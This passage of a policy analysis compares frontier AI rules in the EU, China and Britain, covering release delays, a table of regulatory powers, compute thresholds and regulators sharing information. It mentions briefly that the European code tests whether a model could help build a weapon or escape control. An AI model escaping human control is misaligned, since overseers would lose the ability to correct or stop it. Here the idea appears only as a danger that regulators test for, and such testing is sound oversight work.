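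The argument for caution is that Britain depends on foreign models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy law or commercial choices. The AI Act might account for some of the four-point difference between Britain and the EU. That would be a fairly small drawback compared with the powers the Commission gained, although a delay matters more if the model could have helped to fix security flaws.

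### Are the rules converging?

| | European Union | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from ChatGPT's release to binding rules for such models or services | 32 months | 8½ months | No such rules after four years |
| Main target | General-purpose models on the European market | AI services offered to the public | Cyberattacks on essential services (bill) |
| Power to block a model | Commission can order its withdrawal from the market | Regulator can refuse registration or suspend a service | None specific to frontier models |
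| Limit on training compute | None | None | None |
| How easily the rules could change | New legislation needed | Regulator can rewrite them | Government can change policy at will |

Western rules for frontier models are becoming more alike. The EU, California and New York all require large developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work. But the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute is a tenth of the 10²⁶ in both American laws, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 falls between them.

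China's rules overlap with the EU's mainly on familiar harms, such as those from companion chatbots. Both also require labels on some AI-generated content. On frontier models, the overlap is mostly procedural. Chinese officials already test services before release, but they look for forbidden content, whereas the European code focuses on whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control. China and the EU would find it easier to agree on common tests for those two dangers than on what a chatbot may say about politics.

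Governments could build a shared testing and reporting regime from these measures. The measures would be much less useful for a compute cap, because none of the three governments regulates training itself. The EU's notification rule comes closest, since it can let officials learn about a large model before training has finished, but only if the developer intends to sell it in Europe.

Other governments would also need to see what the Commission learns. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. Britain would be an obvious first partner, and its testers could help interpret what developers report. American companies would object much more strongly to an arrangement with China.
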